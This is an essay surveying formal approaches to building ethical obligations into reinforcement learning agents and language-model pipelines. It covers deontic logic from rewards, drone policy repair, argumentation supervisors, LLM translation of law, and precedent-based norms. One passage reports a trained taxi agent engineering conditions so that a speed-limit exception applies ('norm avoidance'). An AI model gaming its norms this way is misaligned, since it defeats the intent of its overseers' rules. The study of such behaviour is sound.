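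Some obligations are about what an agent could do. A lifeguard ought always to be able to reach the water within a minute, even on days when nobody needs help. For any one beach, a designer can list the places that are close enough to the water and penalise the agent for being anywhere else. But no single ordinary reward expresses this duty on every beach, and if someone puts up a fence, the designer has to rewrite the list.

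### Deriving obligations from rewards

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) defines obligations in terms of rewards instead of translating obligations into rewards. Its logic, expected act utilitarianism, builds on Horty's work on agency. A *moment* is a point at which the agent chooses, a *history* is one complete course of events, and an action is the set of histories that it leaves open. The agent α "sees to it that" A, written [α cstit: A], when A is true in every history its action leaves open.

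The value of an action K is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′),

where the sum covers every moment m′ to which K can lead, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available at m′. This matches the way a reinforcement learner values actions. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], when every action with the highest value guarantees A.

In the lake example with one child, wading in is worth 5 and walking on is worth 1, so the agent ought to be in the water. This does not imply that the agent ought to bring the child out, because it could fail at the first attempt and then walk away. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a strategic operator, ⊗[α s-stit: A], which requires A to be true in every history that an optimal policy allows. The optimal policy keeps trying, so the agent has a strategic obligation to bring the child out with probability 1.

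If the rewards for saving two children are equal, saving either child is optimal. The agent is then obliged to save one or the other, as Donagan proposed, but it is not obliged to save the near child or obliged to save the far one. This logic rules out genuine dilemmas for the same reason as standard deontic logic, except that it uses optimal actions where standard deontic logic uses acceptable worlds.

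If the designer lowers the reward for the rescue from 5 to 0.5, the agent ought to walk on to lunch. Most people would say the designer chose the wrong reward. But to say this, they need some idea of what the agent ought to do that does not come from the reward.

### Checking and repairing a policy

The formulas inside the operator can include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never flies over the playground". To check whether an agent has a strategic obligation, a program:

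1. finds the optimal policy;
2. deletes every action that this policy does not take;
3. uses a standard model checker to test the formula on what remains.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a model of a cart balancing a pole. The model had 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions, and checking an obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds.

If several policies are optimal, the program keeps only one. In the case of the two children, if it keeps the policy of saving the near child, it will report that the agent ought to save that child, which is false by the logic's definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the program could check every optimal policy instead.

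In the paper's main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It earns a reward of 10 at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else. The wind blows it off course 30 per cent of the time, and the route with the highest expected reward almost always takes it over a children's playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The paper calls this a moral conflict between delivering quickly to patients and protecting third parties.

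The repair program makes small changes to the policy and leaves the reward alone. At each step, it can calculate which changes would make the drone more likely to avoid the playground and which would increase its expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of combining this information:

| Policy or method | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| original optimal policy | near 0 | 142 |
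| search between the original policy and the most compliant one | almost 1 | about 110 |
| follow the average of both directions | almost 1 | slightly below 110 |
| alternate: improve compliance when below 0.75, otherwise reward | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method earns the most reward because it takes nearly all the risk that the obligation allows. The planner with a tolerance for neglected duties did the same.

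In another test, the agent had to discover the rewards in 24 random grid worlds while obeying a norm against collecting coins, each of which gave a reward of 5. A shield blocked forbidden moves during training. An agent trained with the shield but learning only from rewards had, on average, less than a 20 per cent chance of obeying the norm once the shield was removed. With the alternating method, the chance rose during training but levelled off below the required 75 per cent.

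The logic can also represent a kind of contrary-to-duty obligation. If the checkpoint has a high reward, the drone ought to go there next. If the wind blows it north instead, it ought to return to the start, where it can try again. It has this second obligation only because returning is now the best way to earn the reward. The agent at the lake would have a duty to apologise only if the designer had also rewarded apologies.

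### The circularity

The repaired drone does what its designers want, but under the logic it never had an obligation to avoid the playground, because obligations come from the optimal policy and that policy flies over the playground. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) deals with this by distinguishing two rewards. The explicit reward describes the mission. The norm has an implicit reward, which nobody writes down, and obeying the norm means maximising that reward. The agent should therefore choose the policy that best carries out the mission from among those that maximise the implicit reward.

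They then raise a difficulty for their own account:

1. There may be no Markov reward that captures the norm. Researchers have shown this for some norms in linear temporal logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that it also holds for their probabilistic formulas.
2. In that case, the designer has to assign utilities to whole histories.
3. To decide which histories get a high utility, the designer needs a criterion, and stating it precisely takes a logical formula.

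Logics of this type start from the idea that obligations derive from utilities, but here a norm determines the utility. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this seems to make the utility unnecessary.

Their suspicion appears to be right even for the drone. Suppose some implicit reward were highest for exactly those policies that avoid the playground at least 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the drone tosses a weighted coin before take-off. Eight times in ten it follows a policy that almost always avoids the playground, and otherwise it follows one that almost never does. This drone complies, so it would have to earn the maximum reward. But its expected reward is a weighted average of the two policies' rewards, so both would have to earn the maximum, even though the second policy breaks the norm. Rewarding the drone simply for avoiding the playground doesn't solve this, because the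 best policy would then avoid it 99.8 per cent of the time, and policies near 75 per cent, which the designers accept, would no longer count as obeying the norm.

The algorithms still work, because they use only the formula. But an obligation that comes from a formula the designers chose constrains the agent's pursuit of reward, and does not follow from expected utility.

The algorithm in the 2025 paper starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. It goes through the states one at a time, changing the action in a state if this increases the mission reward and keeps the chance of satisfying the formula high enough. Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that no single permitted change can improve. This policy may be far from the best one. In one test with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best compliant policy had a value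 of 78.71. Adding random changes helped, but in a harder test on the same model, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

They say they are not yet concerned with conflicts between norms. If two norms could not both be satisfied, the algorithm would have no acceptable policy to start from.

### Memory, vectors and constraints

Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that these limits apply to a single number calculated from a fixed state, and that designers can change both.

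The party robot needs only a little memory. If its state records the first guest's portion, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the second portion matches (*aa* or *bb*) and 0 when it does not (*ab* or *ba*). A restraining bolt adds memory in the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markov on the same state space.

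Memory would also have helped the drone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered letting it fly over the playground if it first had its cargo checked at a checkpoint. Without memory, its policy could not change after the visit to take the shorter route, so visiting the checkpoint reduced its expected reward to below 40. They say that visiting the checkpoint would have been the better option if the policy could have changed.

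Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, so an agent cannot remember everything. Memory also does not help with the fair coin toss, because the rule concerns each child's chance of rescue, and a record of which child the agent saved does not show what the other child's chance was.

A vector of rewards, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning, keeps the reasons separate. With one component for each child, saving the near child gives (1,0) and saving the far child gives (0,1). Neither vector is at least as good as the other in both components, so a program can detect a conflict that would appear only as a tie if the rewards were added together. The program could also distinguish this conflict from a choice between two equally good sandwiches, provided the designer had not given each sandwich its own component.

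Someone has to choose a rule for combining the components of the reward vector before it can determine what the agent should do, and that rule contains much of the moral theory. In recent work, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank the components in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this a better fit with moral philosophy than a single reward, but object, as Ross did, that no fixed order of duties holds in every case. They also object that the order includes the agent's own task among the ethical values. If the task is not ranked last, the agent will sometimes put it before morality.

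The objection to a fixed order applies less to a weighted sum, because a slight harm can count for less than an important promise. But the sum needs a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* notes that if ethical rewards are fundamentally incomparable, it is unclear how multi-objective methods could arrive at a single policy. Reason-based agents don't need such a scale because they learn from corrections which reasons take priority over others.

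Constraints outside the reward can express thresholds that no single reward can, such as the drone's 75 per cent. Skalse and Abate list algorithms that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another, and others for strict priority and for caution. So reinforcement learning as a whole has fewer limits than its standard form. But constraints work least well in dilemmas, because a dilemma can leave no acceptable policy, as happened for the planner with a tolerance.

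These replies weaken the claim that reinforcement learning cannot accommodate some moral theories, but they do not support the view that Gabriel opposed. A designer has to know that equality between guests matters before deciding what the robot should remember, and whether duties can be added up before choosing an algorithm. If other people choose the values after the engineers have finished, the engineers may have to start again.

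### The three tests

As with the penalty for the lake agent, different learners can use the same reward function, but changing the function requires retraining. The reward may also stop expressing the norm in a new environment, as the lifeguard's reward would if someone put up a fence. The obligations in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's work can also apply to different learners, but checking them requires a model of the environment.

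When a norm is a separate formula, a designer can change it and check the existing policy against it without any training. If the policy fails the check, the repair program has to search for a new one, although it can start from the old policy.

Expected act utilitarianism fails the third test because it defines the agent's obligations as whatever its optimal policies guarantee. The drone's rule about the playground passes only because the designers chose it without deriving it from the drone's reward.

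## Whether moral facts and rules can be fixed before learning

Even if a norm does not depend on the reward, an agent has to apply it to facts. In most experiments so far, the facts came from a simulator, where the label "a person is in the water" is true whenever someone is in the water. A robot at a real lake would get this label from a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort camera images into categories. The learned part of such a system would therefore affect the verdict before the logic derives anything.

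Another objection is that no finite list of principles can settle what matters in every case, as some philosophers hold. If they are right, a designer could never finish writing the logical part of the system, however good the classifier was.

### One missed fact in a hundred steps

Suppose that at each step the classifier has a 1 per cent chance of missing a relevant fact, and that its errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it labels all 100 steps of a walk correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Sound logic does not improve this figure. If the classifier misses the drowning child, the rescue rule is not triggered, and the reasoner correctly concludes from the facts it has that the agent should go to lunch. To have a 95 per cent chance of labelling the whole walk correctly, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.05 per cent per step.

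The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If the child is in view for five steps and the errors are independent, the classifier will miss the child at all five only once in ten billion walks. But if it misses the child because of glare on the water, it will probably miss the child at the next step too. In the extreme case, it makes no errors on 99 per cent of walks and misses the child at every step on the rest.

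Many classifiers give a probability, but the logics described so far need a yes or a no, so someone has to choose a threshold. This choice is partly a moral one. Suppose that abandoning a child has a penalty of 10 and breaking a promise has a penalty of 1. If the probability that a child is in the water is p, walking on has an expected penalty of 10p, and wading in, which breaks the promise, has a penalty of 1. The agent should therefore wade in when p is above 0.1. If the penalty for abandoning the child is 100, the threshold falls to 0.01. If rescue has strict priority, the threshold falls to zero, and the agent wades in whenever there is any chance that a child is in the water.

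An engineer who fixes the threshold at 0.5 before anyone has chosen the norms has already partly decided how the agent weighs a person's life against something minor, such as a lunch. If the designer later changes the weights, the threshold should change too.

### Principles that leave only the facts to learning

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, accept that machine learning can supply facts but deny that it can supply moral principles. They argue that a normative conclusion cannot validly follow from purely non-normative premises. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter to make racist remarks, but it does not follow that anyone ought to make them. They also distrust professional ethicists' judgments as training data, because research has found that ethicists are as vulnerable to bias as other people. This counts against programs such as GenEth,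 which learn principles from ethicists' verdicts.

Their proposal is to derive a "test proposition" from an ethical principle. The action is ethical only if this proposition is true, and observation, including machine learning, determines whether it is. They write the propositions in quantified modal logic, which adds operators for possibility and belief to "all" and "some":

- **C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)**: agent a regards the reasons C as justifying the action A. This is the agent's action plan.
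- **P(S)**: it is physically possible for S to be true.
- **◇ₐS**: agent a can rationally believe S.

In one example, an ambulance uses its siren and lights whenever they would make it arrive sooner, even if there is no emergency. Let C(a) be "the ambulance can arrive sooner with siren and lights" and A(a) be "the agent uses them". The generalization principle requires agents to be able to believe that their reasons would still hold if everyone to whom those reasons apply did the same. This gives the test proposition

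◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

The test then runs as follows:

1. Suppose every ambulance uses its siren whenever this would save time.
2. Other drivers realise that a siren seldom means an emergency, and most stop giving way.
3. The siren no longer saves time, so C(a) is false.
4. The agent cannot rationally believe that everyone follows the plan and that C(a) is still true. The test proposition is false, so the plan is unethical.

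Only the second step needs evidence about the world. If drivers would give way no matter how often they heard a siren, the plan would pass. The principle itself passes the third test of independence because it does not refer to any reward or learned policy.

The evidence may be hard to get, though, because no recording of present-day traffic shows how drivers behave when every ambulance always uses its siren. A learner would have to predict behavior in conditions unlike those in its data, which is harder than recognising a child in the water.

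Another of their examples is closer to a moral dilemma. A pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another car close behind it. The driver will hit the pedestrian unless they brake, but braking may cause a rear-end collision. The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent has to believe are inconsistent with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Failing to brake is inconsistent with any plan that requires the pedestrian to be alive and uninjured. The principle permits braking because the second driver might avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable", so the driver should brake.

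This test treats a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a collision like a 99 per cent chance. If the second vehicle were a full bus that would almost certainly crash, braking would still pass. A learned model might also give the pedestrian a 0.1 per cent chance of jumping clear, and then failing to brake might pass as well. Someone still has to set the threshold below which a rational agent may ignore a chance.

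In the tunnel dilemma, the principle seems to rule out both options. If the car is certain to kill either the child or Sarah, each action is inconsistent with somebody's plans. Comparing utilities would not help, because Kim and colleagues compare them only among actions that pass the other tests. If Sarah might survive hitting the wall, swerving passes the principle's test and there is no dilemma.

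They also require the part of the system that makes ethically relevant decisions to consist of rules. This keeps the principles separate from learning by excluding agents whose choices come from a trained policy. They mention that engineers can extract rules that approximate a trained system's behavior and perhaps evaluate those. Such an evaluation would be only as accurate as the approximation.

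### A pipeline from stakeholders to a trained taxi

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, does use a trained policy. The thesis compares a reward-seeking agent to Pinocchio and its supervisor to Jiminy Cricket, who advises the puppet on right and wrong. Its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, evaluates the agent's actions during training and sends the agent a signal for each violation.

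The designer supplies the norms, such as "do not stop on the road". Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or law enforcement, has a model containing arguments about when a norm applies. The labels can come from hand-written conditions, small functions (such as one that counts nearby cars), or another AI system, such as an image classifier or a language model.

To decide whether a norm is in force, the program combines the stakeholders' arguments. Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road:

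1. The taxi company's argument, "the vehicle is a taxi", attacks the norm against stopping.
2. Law enforcement's argument, "there is a parking spot nearby", attacks the taxi company's argument.
3. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the program accepts it and rejects the taxi company's argument.
4. The norm no longer has an accepted attacker, so it is in force and the taxi has violated it.

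Without a parking spot, the program accepts the taxi company's argument and sets the norm aside. If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the norm's status is still undecided, the program treats the norm as not in force, which favours the agent. A designer might prefer the opposite default for a norm that protects lives.

When two norms in force conflict, the learner resolves the conflict by first minimising expected violations and then maximising reward, as Neufeld's agents do. In the basic version, every violation counts equally, so leaving a child to drown is treated as no worse than missing lunch. Alcaraz suggests fixing this by weighting or ranking the norms.

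The tests used a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with two stakeholders and three norms: do not drive on the pavement, do not speed and do not stop on the road.

| World | What was different | What the taxi did |
|---|---|---|
| A | the basic version | learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points |
| B | waiting without a passenger cost nothing | earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation |
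| C | a simulated operator sometimes removed the exception to the speed limit | learned to obey the operator |
| D | driving on the pavement offered a shortcut | a strict agent avoided the shortcut, while one that tolerated a single violation took it |

The labels came from the simulator's record of the grid, so these tests do not show how the system performs with a faulty classifier.

World B shows a different problem with the facts. The speed limit had an exception for late taxis, and the program counted the taxi as late if it had a passenger in the evening. The trained taxi therefore waited until evening so that it could drive fast. Every label was correct and the taxi broke no norm, but it had arranged for the exception to apply. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". A perfect classifier would not have prevented it, because the agent's policy determined the facts to be classified.

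An operator can switch a familiar norm on or off after training if the agent has practised with such changes. Changing the norm itself or adding a new one is not feasible, because the agent has not learned to comply with it. Alcaraz also suggests removing the stakeholders' models after training to protect their privacy. A stakeholder who then thought of a new exception could not affect the taxi's behaviour unless it was retrained.

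Because writing exceptions takes a lot of work, the thesis also presents ARIA, an algorithm that builds a graph of arguments from records of past decisions. On six standard datasets, including medical diagnoses and congressional votes, the basic version predicted the recorded answers with 91.5 per cent accuracy on average. It reached 98.4 per cent on test data from a small set of Moral Machine decisions. In one crash scenario, its graph favoured saving two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally. One explanation it generated cited the legal crossing and the equal number of children on each side.

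Such a graph makes patterns of choices easier to inspect, but Kim and colleagues would object that it describes what people chose without showing that they chose rightly. The taxi experiments used hand-written exceptions, so they do not show how an agent would behave with exceptions ARIA had learned.

### Language models as judges and translators

Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an earlier attempt to learn moral verdicts without any formal representation. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It handled some exceptions that nobody had written down as rules. But it had no list of duties that a designer could edit, and it did not record a conflict between the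 bear's life and the child's.

More recent work uses language models to translate written norms into logic and leaves the verdict to a separate reasoner. This could save a great deal of labour, since an experienced person can translate only four or five pages of law a day, according to Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. They had several models translate passages about complaints from an Australian telecommunications code and compared the results with 52 rules that experts had written. A model's rule matched if its conditions and conclusion both had the same meaning as those of an expert's rule.

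| Model and method | Rules produced | Matching rules | Share of its rules that matched | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with further training, best result | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because the comparison penalised the models for justified rules that the experts had left out. In the experiments in this comparison, the models never confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition.

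The models had more trouble using names consistently. Where the experts always wrote `resolvable15Days`, the models used variants such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`. A reasoner treats these as unrelated facts, so a rule that needs one of them will not apply when another is true. This made the labelling problem worse before any classifier was involved. In one case, a rule about closing complaints depended on compliance with other clauses, but none of the translated rules for those clauses used the same names, so the rule could never take effect.

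The translations also leave out the ranking of the rules, which Horner and colleagues postponed because few rankings occurred in their data. One of the examples in their prompt shows why this matters. A supplier must keep a customer's personal information confidential, except where managing a complaint with the ombudsman requires otherwise. Two of the rules in the translation are, in simplified form:

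```
personal_information, not_subject_to_privacy_act  ⇒  O ¬disclose
personal_information, ombudsman_request           ⇒  O disclose
```

If the ombudsman asks such a supplier for the information, both rules apply. Without a ranking, each rule blocks the other and the supplier has no obligation either way. The translation includes both rules but omits the ranking that resolves the conflict.

All the models in this study were at least a year old by October 2026, and newer ones may reuse names more reliably. But a better model cannot remove disagreement about what the law means. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced people independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3 per cent of their rules had the same meaning. Even after they agreed on a vocabulary, the figure was between 26 and 53 per cent. So someone who fixes the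 rules before learning starts is also choosing one of several interpretations.

The choice of logic matters too. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns institutional policies into formulas. For example, it represents "Students must register before classes begin" as

∀x(Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))).

The pipeline adopts the axioms of standard deontic logic, which rule out conflicting obligations. If one policy requires a student to attend an exam and another requires anyone with an infectious illness to stay at home, the pipeline may translate both policies correctly and still be unable to represent the dilemma of a student who is ill on exam day.

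Language models may also not reason as the chosen logic requires. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can judge if one normative statement follows from another. In one sample item, models must judge whether "It is obligatory to mail a letter" implies "It is obligatory to mail a letter or to burn it". The expected answer is no, and most people would agree. In standard deontic logic the answer is yes, by inheritance, which is known as Ross's paradox. A model that gives the benchmark's answer would therefore contradict a reasoner that uses *PolicyKG*'s axioms.

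Wording can also affect a language model's verdict directly. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how modal expressions such as "must" influence language models' normative judgments. A formal reasoner gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same labels and rules, but if a language model supplies those labels and rules, two descriptions of the same situation could still lead to different verdicts.

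### The case against a finite list of principles

The objection about rules draws on two philosophers. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that what a virtuous person knows cannot be reduced to a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that morality depends on principles at all. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it stops being a reason if you discover that they stole the book from a library.

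Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) applied this view to machines, particularly autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Whether a fact counts for or against an action can depend on any other feature of the situation.
2. No finite list of principles can anticipate every feature that might matter.
3. Anyone who applies such a list mechanically will therefore reach the wrong verdict in some cases.
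4. People can recognise these cases because they have abilities beyond following rules, such as moral imagination and the ability to perceive a fact as morally relevant.
5. Machines cannot have these abilities, so they cannot replicate human moral judgment.

The last step is the easiest to doubt. Delphi distinguished saving a child from pleasing one without applying a written list of principles. A critic can object that it only imitated human judgments, but that objection is about what moral understanding is and depends little on the list being finite. People also have finite brains, so the argument cannot show that no finite system could judge well.

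The first three steps count more strongly against separating logic from learning. They suggest that the written principles will always be incomplete, and that something able to respond to unforeseen cases will have to fill the gaps. A trained network is the obvious candidate, but if it did, the moral theory would no longer be separate from what the agent had learned.

Kim and colleagues reply that even particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not treat every case alike. They think moral reasoning is fundamentally rule-based. Someone who understands why it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary also understands why it is wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane, because the same rule covers both.

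The rule in this example has no exceptions because a lie with a good enough excuse doesn't count as "gratuitous". A camera can't detect whether a lie is gratuitous, so a classifier would have to learn which excuses are good enough, which is a moral question.

Solving one of the two objections to separation therefore tends to make the other worse. Simple labels such as position and speed make the classifier's task easier, but the rules then need a long and perhaps endless list of exceptions. The rules can be short and stable if they use labels such as "gratuitous", because the learned classifier then makes many of the moral judgments.

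### Rules whose priorities are open to argument

A defender of rules can accept Dancy's example without accepting his conclusion, because Horty's default logic allows one rule to cancel the reason that another gives. The designer could write "if you borrowed a book from someone, return it to them" and add a rule that cancels this reason when the book is stolen. Borrowing then gives a reason to return the book to the lender only when it isn't stolen, as Dancy wanted, but both verdicts still follow from rules.

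Priorities can work the same way. The designer could write one rule that ranks rescue above promises when a life is at risk and another that ranks it below them when a lifeguard is already in the water, rather than always ranking rescue higher. If someone questions one of these rules, a further rule can settle which prevails. The taxi's stakeholders argue about exceptions in much the same way, although the ranking of the stakeholders is fixed.

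The list of excluding rules and ranking rules has no end either, as a particularist will point out, but this matters less than it would for a list of strict principles. An unforeseen exception makes a strict principle false, whereas a default rule is meant to hold only normally, so a new exception adds to the theory without contradicting it. The agent may still act wrongly the first time it meets the unforeseen case, without detecting that anything is missing.

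### Rules built from precedents

In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, Canavotto and Horty (2022) propose that machines acquire norms the way common law judges develop rules, case by case rather than as a complete set written in advance. A judge decides the current case, gives a reason, and leaves later courts to follow the decision or explain why a new case is different. One application in the paper is a robot childminder.

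In Horty's model of legal precedent, each case has factors that favour one side or the other. The decision-maker chooses a side and cites some of the factors that favour it. The decision ranks the cited factors above all the factors on the losing side taken together. Later decisions must be consistent with the earlier rankings.

Suppose a judge instructs the lake agent through a series of cases, and that in the second the friend is diabetic and the agent is carrying their insulin:

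| Case | Factors for the rescue | Factors for meeting the friend | Decision | Ranking it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | someone is drowning | promise | rescue, because someone is drowning | drowning above promise |
| 2 | someone is drowning | promise, insulin | rescue, because someone is drowning | drowning above promise and insulin together |
| 3 | someone is drowning, the person is a child | insulin | rescue | none |

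The insulin is a new factor in the second case, so the judge could have sent the agent to the friend without contradicting the first decision. The second decision settles the third case, where the reasons for the rescue are at least as strong and the reasons against it are weaker.

This partly answers the objection about rules. Nobody has to anticipate the insulin, and the first decision does not commit the judge to a principle that covers it. Requiring consistency also rules out the pair of opposite rankings that could otherwise result from the moral judge's corrections. Unlike GenEth, which relearns a whole principle from its cases, a system of precedents can grow one decision at a time.

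The order of the cases can affect the result. If the judge had sent the agent to the friend in the second case because of the insulin, the third case would have been open again. Agents with different histories could therefore follow different rules, but designers can avoid this by giving every agent the same precedents, which would not depend on how any agent had learned to walk or swim.

Precedents do not help with the labels, because each agent still has to recognise the factors. They also do not fully answer Dancy's objection, because in this model a factor always favours the same side. Having borrowed the stolen book would still count in favour of returning it to the thief, although the theft would outweigh it. You would take the book to the library on either view, but if the borrowing still counts, you might owe the thief an explanation.

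The two children in the lake raise a further difficulty. Suppose the judge picks the near child arbitrarily and cites the fact that the near child is drowning. The decision ranks that factor above the fact that the far child is drowning, so every later agent must save the near child too, as if being closer to the shore gave a child a stronger claim. To prevent this, the judge needs a way to record that the agent could permissibly have saved either child.
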